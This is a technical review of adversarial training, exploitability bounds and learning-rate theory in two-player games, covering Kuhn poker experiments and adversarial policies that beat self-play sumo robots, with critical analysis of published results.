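G is the largest improvement that the current gradient predicts for a switch to any other policy. If G is zero, the current policy is already optimal, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a local optimum. Each state has a ratio, which is the share of time (discounted by γ) that an optimal policy spends there divided by the probability that a game starts there. The mismatch coefficient C is the largest of these ratios. If an optimal policy spends 20% of its time in a state where 1% of games start, C is at least 20. If no games start in that state, C is infinite and the inequality gives no bound.

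With two players, the coefficient covers every policy either player might use against a best-responding opponent. It is infinite in chess because every game starts from the same position and then reaches others. Starting some training games from later positions would make the coefficient finite if those positions included every state that matters. Another of Cen and Chi's inequalities implies that if a tenth of the training games still began at the normal starting position, a learner's shortfall from that position would be at most ten times its average shortfall in training.

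The theorem limits the average exploitability of the policies in a run, which is a stronger guarantee than that the mixture of past policies is safe. If the average is at most δ, no more than a tenth of the policies can have an exploitability above 10δ. A policy drawn at random is therefore probably safe, which is why both algorithms end with a random draw. But the final policy, which most people would keep, could still be one of the more exploitable ones.

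### The earlier theorem and the number of iterations

The result for two learning rates comes largely from Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*. They studied two players who learn by policy gradients, each seeing only the state and their own actions and rewards. They proved that the slower learner's policies approach an equilibrium on average. The players still need to coordinate a little, by agreeing in advance on who will learn slowly.

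Daskalakis and colleagues cite a 1990 precedent by Anne Condon, who studied games in which only one player acts in each state. She showed that learning can cycle if both players keep switching to best responses, but converges if one player improves step by step while the other plays a best response.

The 2021 theorem by Daskalakis and colleagues requires every step to have some chance of ending the game. Liu and colleagues extend the theorem by replacing this requirement with discounting. They also allow for an attack budget by treating the original opponent's share of the actions as part of the game's rules. Their analysis of the min-oracle algorithm is new, although Daskalakis and colleagues had already remarked that their own methods would cover that case.

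The number of iterations that Liu and colleagues state for the min-oracle algorithm appears to be too low. Their proof replaces φ with a version that has its kinks smoothed. In matching pennies, the smoothed version has a slope of −2x when x is between −1/2 and 1/2, and a slope of −1 or 1 outside that range. The proof first shows that the squared slope, averaged over T iterations, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. It then shows that a small slope implies low exploitability.

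For the second step, Liu and colleagues cite a lemma from Daskalakis and colleagues. The original lemma bounds the exploitability by a constant times the size of the slope. Liu and colleagues use the square of the slope instead, but matching pennies shows that this can't be right. At x = 0.01, the exploitability is 0.01 and the squared slope is 0.0004. At x = 0.001, the exploitability is 0.001 and the squared slope is 0.000004. As x approaches zero, the squared slope shrinks much faster than the exploitability, so no constant works for every x.

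With the original lemma, average exploitability shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4) instead of 1/√T. The min-oracle algorithm still converges, but it needs about 1/δ⁴ iterations instead of 1/δ². This doesn't affect the result for two learning rates, because its proof uses a different lemma.

Here is how the proven iteration counts grow as the target error δ shrinks, leaving out all constants:

| Method | Iterations needed | Increase when δ is halved |
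|---|---|---|
| Exploitability descent with counterfactual values | 1/δ² | 4 times |
| Min oracle, as Liu and colleagues state it | 1/δ² | 4 times |
| Min oracle, with the original lemma | 1/δ⁴ | 16 times |
| Two learning rates, exact gradients | 1/δ¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| Two learning rates, gradients from sampled games | 1/δ^12.5 | about 5,800 times |

The rows aren't directly comparable on computing time, because exploitability descent and the min-oracle algorithm require a full best response at every iteration, while the methods with two learning rates require only a gradient step for each player.

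These figures are all upper bounds, and training can be much faster. With a min oracle, matching pennies takes only about 1/δ steps. The theorem's learning rates are also conservative. They are proportional to δ⁸ for the victim and δ⁴ for the attacker, so at δ = 0.1 the attacker learns about 10,000 times faster, ignoring constants. In matching pennies, a ratio of 100 is enough for the same error.

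The constants are even less practical. In the result for sampled games, the bound is proportional to 1/ζ^48.5, where ζ is the smallest chance that the game ends at any given step. If that chance is one in ten, this factor alone exceeds 10⁴⁸. Daskalakis and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the bound and that it can almost certainly be improved. The theorem supports using two learning rates, but it can't be used to decide how long to train or which ratio to choose.

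### Guarantees for the final policy

In *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022) prove that the final policy converges. They add an entropy bonus to each player's reward, which gives the game a single equilibrium in which both players keep some randomness. With a fixed bonus, gradient steps approach this equilibrium at an exponential rate. Reducing the bonus during training then brings the policies to an equilibrium of the original game.

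Reaching an error of δ takes at most about 1/δ³ gradient updates if the bonus shrinks in stages, so halving the error multiplies this bound by 8. If the bonus instead shrinks a little at every update, the error after k updates is proportional to 1/k^(1/3), which is the same rate.

One reason for the improvement is that, with the bonus, each player's shortfall from a best response is at most a constant times the square of the gradient, as Zeng and colleagues show. The constant grows as the bonus shrinks or as any action's probability approaches zero, so the bonus can't shrink too quickly.

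Zeng and colleagues still assume both players see the state and that their policies are tables. They also require every state to have some chance of being the starting state. Liu and colleagues say the same technique would extend their own theorem to the final policy, but they don't write out the proof.

Another approach, the extragradient method, might not need unequal learning rates. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the new point, and then apply those gradients from where they started. In matching pennies with steps of 0.1, this multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.9901 at each iteration, whereas ordinary simultaneous steps multiply it by 1.01. Daskalakis and colleagues found that the method also converged in their experiments on small Markov games, but they could not prove that it always does and left the question open. The usual proof relies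 on a condition that fails even in some games with a single state.

### Hidden cards and neural networks

Kuhn poker violates the assumption that both players see the state. Treating each information set as a state doesn't solve the problem. Every hand starts with the deal, so none starts where player 1 has checked the king and faces a bet, and the mismatch coefficient is therefore infinite. The ordinary gradient can then get stuck, as it does when player 1 never checks the king.

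Exploitability descent largely fills this gap for the min-oracle algorithm. It is nearly the same method, and its guarantee covers games with hidden information as long as the updates use counterfactual values and the policies are stored as tables. For policy gradients in self-play, the 2024 proof by Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar also covers hidden information, but it only shows that the best policy visited during training converges to a regularised equilibrium. Neither result covers an attacker that merely learns faster than the victim. The case for using two learning rates in Kuhn poker therefore rests on experiments and the analogy with Markov games.

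The results for poker-like games don't carry over easily to Markov games either. Daskalakis and colleagues note that rewriting a Markov game as a game tree can make it exponentially larger as the game gets longer. A guarantee that depends on the number of information sets is then of little use.

Neural networks create a further problem because most of them use a softmax to turn their outputs into probabilities. A softmax causes the same problem in a tabular policy. It multiplies the gradient for each action by the action's current probability, so an action with a probability of 0.001 gets a very small gradient, however good it is. Cen and Chi describe one-player problems in which softmax policy gradient needs a number of steps that grows faster than exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) just to reduce the error to 0.15. The theorem for adversarial training avoids this problem because it assumes the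 probabilities are updated directly, which isn't possible with a network.

In a real network, changing a parameter affects the policy in many situations, so improving it in one can make it worse in another. In general, Lockhart and colleagues prove only that following the worst-case gradient leads to a local optimum. To prove that it reaches an equilibrium in a Markov game, they assume that the policy is stored as a table and that every state has a nonzero chance of being visited.

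Finally, the attacker in a large game is a network, and it may fail to keep up with the victim. A faster learning rate doesn't help if the attacker is stuck at a local optimum or never explores the situations in which the victim is weak. The victim's training score may then rise even though the victim is no less exploitable.

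## What the Kuhn poker experiments show

Liu and colleagues tested both their algorithms on Kuhn poker, where they could measure the victim's exploitability exactly. Victims that trained against the min oracle improved fastest, became the least exploitable and varied least between runs. Training against an attacker that learned much faster than the victim worked almost as well, and training with equal learning rates for both players worked less well. The results agree with the theory, although its proofs don't cover hidden cards or neural networks.

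### Equal and unequal learning rates

The experiment used OpenSpiel's version of Kuhn poker. Each policy was a neural network with 128 units per hidden layer, more than enough to represent six probabilities. The min oracle searched the game tree for an exact best response. In the other runs, the attacker was also a neural network, and Liu and colleagues varied the ratio of its learning rate to the victim's. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

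The experiments repeated the comparison with two policy gradient methods, A2C and regret policy gradient (RPG). A2C evaluates an action by the result that followed it. RPG estimates the value of every action and adjusts the policy to reduce regret, the amounts by which the better actions exceed the policy's average value. The results had the same pattern with both methods. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because every decision in Kuhn poker has only two actions. With two actions, reducing regret pushes the probabilities in the same direction as an ordinary policy gradient, so the methods differ mainly in how they estimate action values.

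A short calculation suggests why equal rates do badly. Suppose player 1 always bets the king and both players have learned the easy decisions. Four probabilities remain. Player 1 bets the jack with probability b and calls with the queen, after checking, with probability t. Player 2 calls with the queen with probability c and bets the jack after a check with probability d. Player 1's average result is then

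V = −1/18 − ½(b − 1/3)(c − 1/3) + ½(t − 2/3)(d − 1/3).

As a check, setting b = t = c = 0 and d = 1 gives −1/3, the king-only policy's payoff against its best response. Each product in the formula has the same form as the payoff in matching pennies, but with the balance point moved. If player 1 bluffs too much, player 2 calls more, player 1 then bluffs less, player 2 calls less, and the cycle repeats.

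With exact gradients and small, equal steps, all four probabilities eventually swing by about 1/3 above and below their balance points, and player 1's exploitability can reach 2/9. If the attacker's steps are 100 times larger than the victim's, player 1's probabilities swing by only about 1/30, and its exploitability stays below about 0.02. Real training is noisier, and player 1 may start checking the king, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

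Liu and colleagues plot their results as curves and give no final values, so it's hard to say how large the improvement was. The curves shouldn't end at zero, because the paper defines exploitability without subtracting the game value. The experiments also use five seeds, which is few for comparing variances.

The baselines limit the result further. According to the paper's introduction, the method outperforms self-play and fictitious play in tasks like Kuhn poker and robot sumo, but the Kuhn graphs compare only the min oracle, different ratios and a single rate. They don't include PPO with a well-tuned entropy bonus or magnet, which left little exploitability when Maidment and colleagues tried it in the same game. The experiment is good evidence that unequal rates beat equal ones when the rest of the method stays the same, but it doesn't show that adversarial training beats well-regularised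 self-play.

### Exploitability descent in four small games

Lockhart and colleagues tested exploitability descent, which is closely related to the min-oracle algorithm, on Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, liar's dice with one die each, and a four-card version of Goofspiel. With policies stored as tables, it lowered NashConv about as fast as CFR and fictitious play.

All of the published results use counterfactual values. In early runs with ordinary action values, progress sometimes stalled. Lockhart and colleagues suspect a numerical problem, because an ordinary action value is an average over the hands in which a situation arises, and it's undefined if the opponent's play prevents that situation. In Kuhn poker, player 2 never faces a bet when player 1's best response never bets, so the ordinary value of calling with the queen is zero divided by zero. The counterfactual value is zero, which leaves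 the policy unchanged.

The tested version also lacks a proven rate of convergence. It uses a softmax to produce its probabilities, while the theorem covers a version that replaces invalid probabilities with the nearest valid ones.

In the neural version, a single network played both seats. Lockhart and colleagues tried one to five hidden layers, three layer widths, four strengths of regularisation and a range of learning rates, and plotted the best result for each game. The networks' exploitability fluctuated more than that of the tabular methods, but in two of the four games the networks came closer to equilibrium than any tabular method did in the same number of iterations. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that a network can apply a pattern from one situation to others, which a table can't do. Choosing the best of at least 60 combinations of settings probably also made the networks' results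 look better.

The text gives no final figure for Kuhn poker. Its only neural result is an exploitability of 0.08 in Leduc hold'em, at most a few percent of the exploitability Timbers and colleagues measured for random play. So using neural networks doesn't have to make a policy badly exploitable in a small game, at least when the attacker computes an exact best response and training updates every information set at every iteration.

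### Agents built to profit from weak opponents

Two papers from 2026 use small poker games to pursue a different goal, winning more from weak opponents than an equilibrium policy would. AlphaExploitem, by Murgoci and colleagues, is a PPO agent that uses a record of its earlier hands against an opponent to adapt to that opponent. It trains against past versions of itself and seven simple hand-written policies. One of the hand-written policies, the "nit", plays the king-only policy when it moves first.

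For each opponent, Murgoci and colleagues computed the best-response ceiling, which is the most that any player could win from it. The figures are chips per hand, averaged over both seats:

| Opponent | Behaviour | Ceiling | Equilibrium play wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | Never bets or calls | 1.000 | 0.144 |
| Jack bettor | Bets only jacks | 0.417 | 0.036 |
| Calling station | Bets only kings, calls with most hands | 0.375 | 0.096 |
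| Constant bettor | Bets or calls with every card | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Maniac | Bets jacks and kings, calls with every queen | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| Nit | Bets and calls only with kings | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| Queen bettor | Bets only queens | 0.217 | 0.166 |
| Average | | 0.406 | 0.079 |

AlphaExploitem won about 0.38 per hand from these opponents, more than 90% of the average maximum. It won only 0.09 when the researchers hid the earlier hands from it, so most of the gain came from adapting. A baseline trained only against past versions of itself won about 0.03, less than equilibrium play wins. The folder alone accounts for more than a third of the available winnings, but AlphaExploitem also outperformed the comparison agents against every other opponent.

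Against seven opponents it hadn't met in training, the agent won 0.10 per hand. Equilibrium play wins 0.038, and the paper's listed ceilings on winnings average 0.203. The ceiling of 0.333 for an opponent that alternates between the maniac and the folder every 50 hands looks too low. An agent that recognised each phase could win 0.25 per hand in one and 1 in the other, an average of 0.625.

Murgoci and colleagues didn't report how exploitable AlphaExploitem itself is. They tested its safety by playing it against an equilibrium policy, but an agent that never returned to safe play after meeting a nit could pass that test. To win the full 1/3 per hand from a nit who moves first, player 2 must bet every jack after a check and fold every queen to a bet. Even the safest policy that does this can lose 1/3 per hand to a player 1 who anticipates it, yet it gets exactly the game value against the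 equilibrium policy used in the test.

A full test would also have to cover more than one hand. An opponent could play very cautiously at first, wait for AlphaExploitem to adjust, and then change style. A hand of Kuhn poker can play out in thirty ways, so a session of 100 hands, the length used in training, can play out in about 10¹⁴⁸ ways. Enumerating these is impossible, but training an attacker against AlphaExploitem could still give a lower bound on its exploitability. The version without access to earlier hands is an ordinary Kuhn policy, so its exact exploitability would be quick to compute.

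The evidence for StratFormer, by Caen and colleagues, has the same gap. They tested it only in Leduc hold'em, against twelve opponents with exploitabilities from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds per hand. On average, it won 0.106 more per hand than an equilibrium policy did on the same deals. Most of this gain came from the wildly aggressive opponent, without which the average is 0.041. Against an opponent that called too often, StratFormer did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play, apparently because it kept bluffing.

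Caen and colleagues computed exact exploitability for the opponents but not for StratFormer. As evidence that StratFormer is safe, they report that it did nearly as well as the equilibrium policy against an equilibrium opponent. They suggest penalising exploitability directly in future training. Until someone measures the agent's exploitability, neither paper can show how much safety an agent gives up to win more.

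### Whether such small games are informative

Rudolph and colleagues consider small games a poor way to compare learning algorithms. To score well in a game like Leduc hold'em, a policy needs nearly exact equilibrium probabilities in a handful of recurring situations. In a large game, its probabilities needn't be so precise, but it has to play well in a vast number of situations that didn't come up in training. Even so, 21 of the 24 earlier papers they list used Leduc hold'em.

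Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, so ten million training steps would visit each one over 800,000 times on average. Abrupt Dark Hex has 27 million, so the same number of steps would leave at least 63% of them unvisited, even if no step repeated an information set.

Results for two algorithms support the objection that doing well in a small game doesn't guarantee a competitive method in a larger one. The original papers on neural fictitious self-play and PSRO both reported exact exploitability in Leduc hold'em, but neither algorithm outperformed ordinary policy gradients when Rudolph and colleagues tried them on larger games.

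The objection is weaker against Liu and colleagues' experiment, which mainly compares versions of one method. In Kuhn poker, every situation comes up often, the network is large enough and exploitability is measured exactly, so unvisited situations and undetected weaknesses can't explain why equal learning rates did worse. The most likely cause is the training dynamics, which the experiment was meant to test. In a large game, a victim could remain exploitable for any of these reasons, and it would be hard to tell them apart.

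The failure of equal learning rates probably carries over to larger games better than the success of unequal ones. Larger games can contain the same cycles between bluffing and calling, and their size would not prevent the cycling. But an attacker in Kuhn poker only has to learn six probabilities to keep up with the victim. In a larger game, it may never find the victim's weakness, however fast it learns.

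Researchers can also add one difficulty at a time to a small game, as Maidment and colleagues did with their control version of Kuhn poker. The poker decisions stayed the same, so the higher exploitability of policies learned in that version must come from the harder exploration and control.

Rudolph and colleagues' software makes an intermediate test possible. It computes a best response in phantom tic-tac-toe, which has six million information sets, in about 27 seconds. Ten thousand victim updates against an exact min oracle would take about 75 hours of best-response calculations. Comparing the exact oracle with learned attackers at several ratios would show whether a faster learning rate is still enough when the attacker has much more to learn.

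## How self-play sumo robots were beaten by trained attackers

Robot sumo is too large a game for anyone to compute an exact best response, so researchers test exploitability by training attackers. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) reported the founding experiment and gave these attackers their name. An adversarial policy is trained to beat one fixed victim and affects it only through ordinary moves in the game. One such policy beat a humanoid sumo wrestler in 88% of bouts after less than 3% as much training as its victim. Against two other wrestlers, attackers trained the same way did worse than ordinary opponents.

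### Two families of robot sumo

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) created two simulated sumo games, Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants, along with several other games, in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. In both sumo games, two robots face each other in a round ring, and each tries to knock the other down or push it out. The humanoid has 17 motorised joints, and the four-legged "ant" has 8. At every time step, a robot's policy sets the torque on each joint.

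Each robot observes its own joint angles and speeds, the forces on its body, the opponent's relative position and joint angles, both robots' distances from the edge, and the time remaining. An attacker can therefore change some of the victim network's inputs just by moving its limbs. Neither robot observes the full state, although the convergence theorem for Markov games requires that players do.

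*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the other family, RoboSumo, to test how quickly a robot can adapt to a changing opponent. Each robot has one of three bodies, called ant, bug and spider, which differ in the number and position of their legs. A robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground within 500 time steps. The designers made the ant and the spider heavier until bouts between different bodies were nearly even. Gleave and colleagues attacked policies from the first family, while Liu and colleagues used RoboSumo, so their win rates are not comparable.

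The two families also treat draws differently:

| Game | Winner's reward | Loser's reward | Each player's reward in a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans, Sumo Ants | +1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| RoboSumo | +2,000 | −2,000 | −1,000 |

Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants are not strictly zero-sum, because both robots lose points in a draw. This penalty is as large as the one for losing, so a robot that can't win gains nothing by forcing a draw.

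### How the victims learned

Bansal and colleagues trained their robots with PPO. For roughly the first tenth of training, the robots also earned rewards for skills such as standing up. After that, they were rewarded only for the result of the bout. Each robot practised against randomly chosen past versions of its opponent, because training against the latest version often let one robot get so far ahead that the other never caught up.

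Bansal and colleagues trained four humanoid wrestlers against different pools of past versions, then matched them against each other. The wrestler trained against only the latest version won 25% of its bouts and lost 53%, while the one trained against versions from the more recent half of training up to that point won 63% and lost 17%. Very long training still produced policies that did well against familiar opponents and badly against those from separate runs. Training several humanoids together reduced this problem.

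The sumo robots were capable wrestlers, but Bansal and colleagues trained them without an entropy bonus, which Rudolph and colleagues later found important for making PPO hard to exploit in games with hidden information. The attacks are therefore a test of self-play against past versions without an entropy bonus, and well-regularised self-play might have held up better.

### The attack and its results

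Gleave and colleagues froze the policies that Bansal and colleagues had published and used PPO to train attackers against these victims. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It could play the victim without limit but had no access to the victim's parameters. Its reward was positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. For each victim, the researchers trained five attackers with different seeds and tested the best one over 1,000 games.

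In Sumo Humans, the attacker learned to kneel stably in the centre of the ring. The first victim tried to tackle it and fell over in 88% of bouts. Attackers won only 62% of bouts against the second victim and 45% against the third. In both cases, the best ordinary opponent, another policy from the same published collection, won more often, so these two attacks would fail the check that Holeček and Lisý use.

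The attack worked better in You Shall Not Pass, a game between two humanoids in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The trained blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up. Instead, it lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. A sumo wrestler can't use this tactic, because it loses as soon as it falls.

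Gleave and colleagues also changed the rule for winning at sumo. A bout was originally a draw if a robot fell before its opponent had touched it. They counted such a fall as a win for the robot left standing, so that an attacker could win without contact. This didn't penalise the victim for something it had learned was harmless, because a draw had earned it as little reward in training as a loss. But under the original rule, the victim's training partners got no reward for making it fall untouched, so they had no reason to learn how.

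### Why the attacks worked

The best evidence comes from hiding the attacker from the victim. Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" runner, which used the same policy but always received a typical starting position in place of the blocker's real one. The table gives the blocker's win rates in You Shall Not Pass:

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
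| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

As expected, masking hurt the runner against an ordinary blocker. Against the attacker, it raised the runner's win rate from 14% to 99%. The attacker's body was still just as much in the way, so the normal runner must have been losing because of how it reacted to what it observed.

The best runner therefore depends on the blocker, and the best blocker depends on the runner. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors and suggests that self-play may leave policies vulnerable because it assumes a policy that beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. People would expect this to hold in wrestling, where professionals reliably beat amateurs.

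Gleave and colleagues report that masking had a similar effect in the other games, but the 99% figure is from You Shall Not Pass. The sumo result is harder to interpret because a masked wrestler can't locate the opponent it has to push out. It may stay upright only because it stops trying to tackle the kneeling attacker.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, ran the opposite test and hid the victim from the attacker. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut an ordinary blocker's win rate from 38% to 1%. The win rate of an attacker trained with Gleave and colleagues' method fell only from 56% to 48%, so it barely needed to respond to the runner, its victim. In Sumo Humans, the same kind of attacker needed to see the victim to win, but not to avoid losing. With the victim hidden, its win rate fell from 22% to zero, but its loss rate also fell, from 39% to 17%.

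Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would confuse the victims by using opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of the time in both sumo and You Shall Not Pass. The result is informative in You Shall Not Pass, where a fallen blocker can still win and the runner has to get past it. It is much less informative in humanoid sumo because, as Bansal and colleagues note, a humanoid that moves at random falls within a few steps, which ends the bout before the victim has to deal with anything unusual. A better control would be an opponent that knelt stably but hadn't trained against the victim, which would show whether kneeling alone was enough.

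The researchers also recorded the activations in a victim's network, which are the outputs of its internal units, while it played one ordinary opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these activations and used it to estimate how likely the victim's activations were against other opponents. The activations were least likely against the trained attackers, and almost as unlikely against random opponents.

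In most of the games, unfamiliar ordinary opponents produced activations almost as likely as those from the original opponent. In Sumo Humans, they produced activations as unlikely as those from a random opponent. Since ordinary and random wrestlers also caused unusual activations, such activations alone can't explain the sumo losses. The model was fitted to bouts with a single opponent, so a low likelihood may just mean that the new opponent moves differently.

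Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are easier to attack when the attacker controls more of what they observe. The attacker's joint positions supply 24 of the victim's inputs in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, and the attackers did much worse in Sumo Ants. This fits the hypothesis, but two bodies are too few to establish it. The ants may instead be harder to trick into falling because they have four legs. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the humanoid body and hiding some of the attacker's joints from the victim.

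### From win rates to exploitability

Sumo between two identical robots is symmetric. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the game value must be 0, because any advantage that one player could guarantee would be equally available to the other. Let w be the share of bouts that the attacker wins and l the share that it loses. The victim's exploitability is then at least

w − l.

All the other bouts are losses or draws, so l is at most 1 − w, and exploitability is at least 2w − 1. A win rate above one half therefore proves that the victim is exploitable, however many of the remaining bouts are draws. A lower win rate proves it only if the attacker loses less often than it wins. For the three humanoid victims, the attackers' win rates give these bounds:

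| Victim | Attacker's win rate | Bound if all other bouts are losses | Bound if all other bouts are draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Second | 62% | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Third | 45% | −0.10 | 0.45 |

The largest possible exploitability is 1, so the first victim is highly exploitable. The margin of error over 1,000 bouts is about three percentage points, which is too small to overturn the result for the second victim. Without a count of the draws, the 45% figure does not prove that the third victim is exploitable, and it is not evidence of robustness either.

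These bounds apply to the game with the changed rule. Under the original rule, each attacker win in which the victim fell untouched would count as a draw, which would lower the bound. If that happened in 30% of the first victim's bouts, for example, its bound would fall from 0.76 to 0.46.

The argument from symmetry doesn't work for You Shall Not Pass, because the runner and the blocker have different tasks and nobody knows the game value. The blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 86% when the attacker replaced the ordinary policy, so the original pair was not in equilibrium. The runner's exploitability could still be zero if a perfect blocker could stop every runner 86% of the time. That seems unlikely, since the masked runner easily gets past the same attacker and further training can teach a runner to beat it. But a runner that beats one blocker may lose to another, so neither fact sets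 an upper limit on a perfect blocker's win rate.

An attacker's high win rate doesn't show whether the victim has a hidden weakness or lacks skill, because a generally better wrestler would win most bouts too. Either makes the victim exploitable. To show that the weakness is hidden, researchers also need evidence that the victim does well against ordinary opponents.

### How draws change the picture

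Bui and colleagues provide that evidence, and they report draws separately from wins. Their own attacker trains alongside a second network that learns to imitate the victim, and it uses this network's predictions of the victim's next action. They compared it with an ordinary opponent, with Gleave and colleagues' method and with a method from *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-Player Competitive Games*, published in 2021. The last column is the attacker's average score, with draws counted as zero:

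| Game | Attacker | Wins | Draws | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | Ordinary opponent | 7% | 0% | 93% | −0.86 |
| Sumo Humans | Gleave and colleagues' method | 22% | 39% | 39% | −0.17 |
| Sumo Humans | 2021 method | 36% | 41% | 23% | +0.13 |
| Sumo Humans | Bui and colleagues' method | 73% | 15% | 12% | +0.61 |
| Sumo Ants | Ordinary opponent | 39% | 17% | 44% | −0.05 |
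| Sumo Ants | Gleave and colleagues' method | 10% | 31% | 59% | −0.49 |
| Sumo Ants | 2021 method | 2% | 79% | 19% | −0.17 |
| Sumo Ants | Bui and colleagues' method | 2% | 79% | 19% | −0.17 |

The humanoid victim was good at sumo but had a serious weakness. It beat an ordinary opponent in 93% of bouts but lost 73% to the strongest attacker. Researchers who tried only Gleave and colleagues' method would have found no proof of this weakness, because that method's attacker lost more bouts than it won.

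None of the attackers came out ahead in Sumo Ants, so these results give no useful lower bound on exploitability there. Bui and colleagues explain that an ant can easily get a draw by jumping to the ground before its opponent touches it. The attackers' training goals also help explain the results. Gleave and colleagues' attacker gets the same penalty for a draw as for a loss, so its training doesn't favour draws over losses. The two later methods maximise the difference between the attacker's reward and the victim's. Both robots receive −1,000 in a draw, so the difference is zero, which is better than a loss. As a result, the later attackers drew 79% of their bouts.

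According to *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-Player Competitive Games*, the earlier attack relies heavily on the assumption that the game is zero-sum. Using the difference between the players' rewards makes the game zero-sum and matches the scoring used for the bounds above, up to a constant factor. But the victims trained for a slightly different game, in which a draw was no better than a loss.

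### Later attacks on the same robots

The published wrestlers are still in use as test cases. *PolicyGuard* (2026), for example, uses them to test a defence against backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that someone has deliberately planted in a policy. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, attacked the humanoids again and reported these success rates:

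| Attack | Sumo Humans | You Shall Not Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues' method | 37% | 51% |
| 2021 method | 51% | 74% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 65% | 85% |

If all of these successes are wins, the 65% figure implies an exploitability of at least 0.30 in Sumo Humans. Gleave and colleagues' attack method has now won 88%, 62% and 45% of sumo matches in their own tests, 22% in Bui and colleagues' tests and 37% in this paper's. The choice of victim, the treatment of draws and luck in training could all contribute to this spread. Ranking attacks within one paper is therefore more informative than comparing win rates across papers.

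## Adversarial training in robot sumo, with full and partial attacker control

In tests by Liu and colleagues, adversarial training made simulated sumo robots much harder to beat. A newly trained attacker scored 0.90 against an undefended robot, where 1 means winning every bout. It scored 0.50, as in an even match, against a robot that had trained with a faster-learning attacker. Each score comes from one attack method with a limited number of training steps, so a stronger attack might still expose a weakness. The experiment also tested attackers that controlled the opponent only part of the time.

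### The attack budget

An attacker who hijacks a robot may have to compete with the robot's original software for control. Liu and colleagues model this with an attack budget e, a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the opponent acts by the attacker's policy with probability e and by its original policy otherwise. If π̂₂ is the original policy and π₂ the attacker's, the victim faces the mixture

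(1 − e)π̂₂ + eπ₂

in every state. The victim's exploitability under the budget is its worst-case loss against such mixtures:

−min over π₂ of V(π₁, (1 − e)π̂₂ + eπ₂).

With e = 1 this is the ordinary worst-case loss, and with e = 0 there is no attack. A larger budget can't hurt an ideal attacker. With a budget of 0.7, for example, it could copy the original policy in four sevenths of its turns to reproduce any attack with a budget of 0.3.

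In Kuhn poker, player 2 acts only once per hand, so the attacker's damage grows in proportion to the budget e. Suppose the victim uses the king-only policy, the original opponent plays the equilibrium, and the attacker bets after every check and folds to every bet. The victim then averages −1/18 − 5e/18 chips per hand. At e = 0.3, it loses 5/36 of a chip per hand, compared with 1/3 under full control.

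In sumo, control can switch between the attacker and the original policy at every step. Over a full bout of 500 steps, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 controls about 150 steps, but its chance of controlling any particular ten steps in a row is only about six in a million. It therefore can't carry out a long manoeuvre without interruption, and has to find actions that do damage even though the original policy controls many of the steps in between. Liu and colleagues also study small budgets because they make attacks harder to notice.

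### A bound that is too loose to help

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward such an attack can take away. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the victim's expected total changes by at most

2e/(1 − γ)².

The bound has two parts. The opponent's new actions can change the reward immediately, which accounts for up to 2e/(1 − γ). They can also lead the game into different states, which accounts for up to 2eγ/(1 − γ)².

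For e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.2/0.0001 = 2,000. But the victim's rewards can't total more than 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so the bound is uninformative. It is informative only when e is less than (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 here. For a budget of 0.3, the smallest in the sumo score table, γ would have to be below 0.4 for the bound to be informative, and then only the next step or two would matter much.

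A tighter bound comes from considering when the attacker first gets control, because until then the game proceeds as it would without an attack. If the first step is step 0, the attacker has acted by step t with probability 1 − (1 − e)^(t+1). From then on, each reward can change by at most 1. Adding up the discounted changes gives a maximum loss of

e / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γe)],

or about 91.7 out of 100 in the same example. No bound that covers every game can be lower. Imagine a game in which the victim earns 1 at every step until the attacker's first action, which stops all further rewards. An attacker who controls one step in ten would then take away 91.7.

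Liu and colleagues conclude from their bound that an attacker needs a large enough budget to do serious damage. This is true in short games and in games where the victim can recover from a setback. But in sumo one fall ends the bout, so a few well-timed steps may be enough.

### How the sumo experiment worked

The experiment used RoboSumo, a set of simulated contests between ants, bugs and spiders. Liu and colleagues trained victims in four ways: adversarial training with a much higher learning rate for the attacker (two timescales), adversarial training with the same rate for both players, self-play, and fictitious play. Each method got 30 million training steps. They then froze each victim and used PPO to train an attacker against it for 20 million steps. The attacker's score is the share of bouts it wins plus half the share it ties.

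Attackers scored lowest against victims trained with two timescales at all three budgets tested (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). This is the experiment's best evidence because each attacker trained specifically against the finished victim.

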